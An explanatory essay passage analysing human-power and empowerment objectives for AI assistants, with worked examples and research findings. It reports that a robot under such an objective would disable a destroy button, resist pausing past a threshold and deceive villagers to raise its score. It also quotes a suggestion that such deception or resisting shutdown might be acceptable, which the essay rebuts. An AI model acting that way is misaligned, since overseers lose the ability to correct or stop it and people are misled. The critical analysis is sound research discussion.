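The robot would usually offer about 19 options. This is an improvement on an empowerment maximizer, which would offer as many as it could. But with about 19 options, the person gets the wrong one almost half the time, and many people would rather have five options and nearly always get what they want. A larger exponent *ζ* would make the menu shorter. If *ζ* were 3, the menu would have nine or ten options, and the person would pick correctly about 70% of the time.

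Mistakes also give the robot a reason to ask for confirmation. Suppose a person orders one of two tasks and presses the wrong button 10% of the time. With *γ* = 0.99, her capability for each task is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks her to confirm once, and 0.958 if it asks twice. The robot therefore asks once and then obeys, since never obeying would leave her unable to complete either task. With the same numbers, the robot in the 2025 version asked twice, because Heitzig and Potham had not discounted the time taken by the final, successful round of questions. The tendency to check seems fairly robust, but the exact behaviour depends on small details of the model.

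The robot would also make binding promises about how it will respond, such as putting accurate labels on its buttons. If a person faces two unlabelled buttons for two tasks, she can only guess, so she has a ½ probability of reaching each goal and her power is −1 bit. With labels, her power is 1 bit. Because the robot can't break its promises, she also depends somewhat less on its whim than Pettit's subjects do on their ruler's, although the robot decides which promises to make.

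### Pausing, destroying and deceiving

A pause button gives people one more choice, but they lose the robot's help when they use it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* considers a person who has about 100 bits of power with the robot running and 90 without it. It concludes that the robot will leave the pause button working if it expects her to pause it less than about 9% of the time. The robot will usually disable a button that would destroy it, because pressing that button would permanently end the robot's help.

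The 9% figure is probably too high. The calculation behind it takes the disempowerment of someone with *y* bits to be *y*^(−*ξη*), whereas the objective uses 2^(−*ξηy*). With the objective's formula and *ξ* = *η* = 1, the limit falls to about 0.1%. Each further bit of help from the robot then roughly halves the limit, so more useful robots would be harder to pause.

The robot may also deceive people about each other. Suppose every family in a fishing village would limit its catch if it expected the others to, but each expects the others to cheat. A robot could falsely tell each family that the rest have agreed. If they believe it, the fish recover and everyone can attain more goals, so lying raises the robot's score on the objective. Under London and Heidari's account of real assistance, this would be deception however many options it created. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising any gap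 between what people believe about each other and what the robot predicts.

They also warn that the robot could gain power faster than the people it serves, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand. To keep people from depending on it too much, they suggest making the robot assume that it might break down at any time, which would give it a reason to leave people able to manage without it.

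Heitzig and Potham reply that it is unclear whether deceiving people or refusing to be switched off is undesirable, since the robot would do these things only when they increase human power as the objective measures it. This reply depends on the measure being right, but people most need to be able to switch the robot off when the measure is wrong.

### Influence, revelation and attainment

In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, published in November 2026, Jaime Ruiz-Serra, Tomáš Gavenčiak and Heitzig work out how individual power is related to empowerment. They connect the two through goal revelation, which is how many bits an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. For a limited period and a family of goals that cannot be attained together, they prove that

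a floor set by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ influence exercised ≤ empowerment

The floor exists because people who usually get what they pursue reveal their goals through the results. If Ana has two equally likely goals and attains whichever she pursues 90% of the time, an observer can correctly guess her goal from the outcome at least that often. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then implies that the outcome reveals at least 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to identify her goal. The next inequality holds because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions. The last holds because empowerment is the most influence she could exercise.

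Raising individual power therefore raises the guaranteed minimum of goal revelation. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show with two examples that raising goal revelation gives no similar guarantee about individual power.

In the first, a person has three steps to enter one of four rooms, and each room is a goal. There is also a board with seven switches that do nothing useful. An assistant can make either the doors or the switches work, but not both.

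| What works | What the person can bring about | Empowerment | Goals she can attain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The switches | At each of three steps, flip one of seven switches or wait: 8³ = 512 sequences | 9 bits | None |
| The doors | Enter one of four rooms at one of three steps, or never: 13 sequences | 3.7 bits | All four |

An assistant maximizing empowerment would choose working switches and leave the doors locked, because empowerment is higher with the switches working. The difference grows with more switches or more time. Individual power is 2 bits with the doors working and minus infinity with the switches working, so an assistant maximizing it would choose the doors.

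In the second example, a machine with two buttons delivers what a person asked for 90% of the time and otherwise fails. Someone then swaps the wires, so she gets the wrong item 90% of the time and never the right one. Her capability for each goal falls from 0.9 to 0. But goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can still infer what she wanted. An assistant that maximized goal revelation would therefore have no reason to repair the machine.

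Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, where every possible outcome was a goal. Empowerment and goal revelation were highest in the same state in 57.8% of the environments. Goal revelation and the floor, which ranks states as individual power does, agreed on the best state in only 41.8%. Chance agreement would be 2%, so the measures are clearly related. Many of the disagreements were between states with almost equal scores. On average, the state with the highest floor had more goal revelation than about 96% of the others. But these environments contained no useless switches or swapped wires, so agreement could be much worse elsewhere. The simulations also used an exponent of 1, which removes the preference for reliability.

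### Would the measure satisfy Sen?

Individual power meets one of Sen's demands better than a record of what people do, because it includes goals a person never pursues. It also accounts for conversion factors, so a robot with a good model would give Boris no credit for owning a bicycle he cannot ride.

It does not meet his demand that options be worth having, because the axiom that only the capabilities matter makes all goals count equally. Three bad jobs that Ana can be sure of getting (1.58 bits) therefore score higher than two good ones (1 bit), as in Pattanaik and Xu's ranking.

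Heitzig and Potham deliberately treat goals alike because people's goals change and nobody can reliably infer them from behaviour. They also note that listing fundamental capabilities is difficult. As a compromise, they suggest the robot could start with no information about people's goals and gradually give more weight to the ones people seem to have. This would reduce the value of jobs that nobody wants. But if a woman has stopped hoping for a job, the robot would also give that job less weight, which brings back the problem of adaptive preferences. A fixed set of weights chosen through public discussion would avoid this, but it would face the same disagreements as every other index.

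The measure also depends on a model of how people would pursue goals they may never have held, and options people don't take are hard to observe. Errors in this model can leave a person worse off even when the goals are right. In the menu example, a robot that overestimated her reliability, setting *b* at 5 instead of 3, would offer her about 147 options. It would predict that she'd get what she wanted half the time, but she would get it only 12% of the time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues accept that their guarantees apply to real people only as far as the model is accurate.

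Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a check that does not rely on such a model. From records of how people use a system, an auditor can calculate how often people achieve the goal they are pursuing and how many of the listed goals a typical outcome satisfies. The two figures together give a minimum for goal revelation. The auditor still has to know what each person was trying to do, and the success rate alone may be more useful, since swapped wires can't inflate it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn against rewarding the system for the result of this check, because that would corrupt the measurement.

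### Who chooses the goals?

The example with the switches favours individual power only because the goal family includes the rooms but not the switches. Suppose every arrangement of the switches also counts as a goal. In three steps, the person can reach 64 arrangements, including the one she starts with, or 6 bits. With the doors working, she can reach four rooms and the starting arrangement, or 2.3 bits. An assistant maximizing individual power would now choose the switches too.

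Heitzig and Potham recognize that the choice of goals can distort the measure, because a designer can divide some goals into many more variations than others. They also worry that training could produce "convenient" goal families and models of the world, leading to wishful thinking. One remedy they suggest is to derive the goals from the model itself, in the simplest case by making every state a goal. Making every state a goal means the designer no longer chooses the list, but it also makes the switches count, and someone still has to decide how finely the model divides the world into states.

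The danger is greater if the robot can influence its own goal family. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues write that a robot maximizing attainment could exploit this, for example by favouring easy goals. They say they are studying the problem and a possible repair in separate work. They do not claim that empowerment, goal revelation or individual power is a safe objective by itself. Heitzig and Potham are more hopeful. They suggest that objectives based on human power might be safer than conventional rewards, but they also call for independent researchers to look for failures.

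They also describe a less ambitious use of the measure, as a limit on a robot pursuing some other task. The robot could help its user in any way that did not reduce people's long-term power. It would then have less reason to look for shortcuts to a higher score, but it could still treat a harmful action as harmless if the goal family left out what people would lose.
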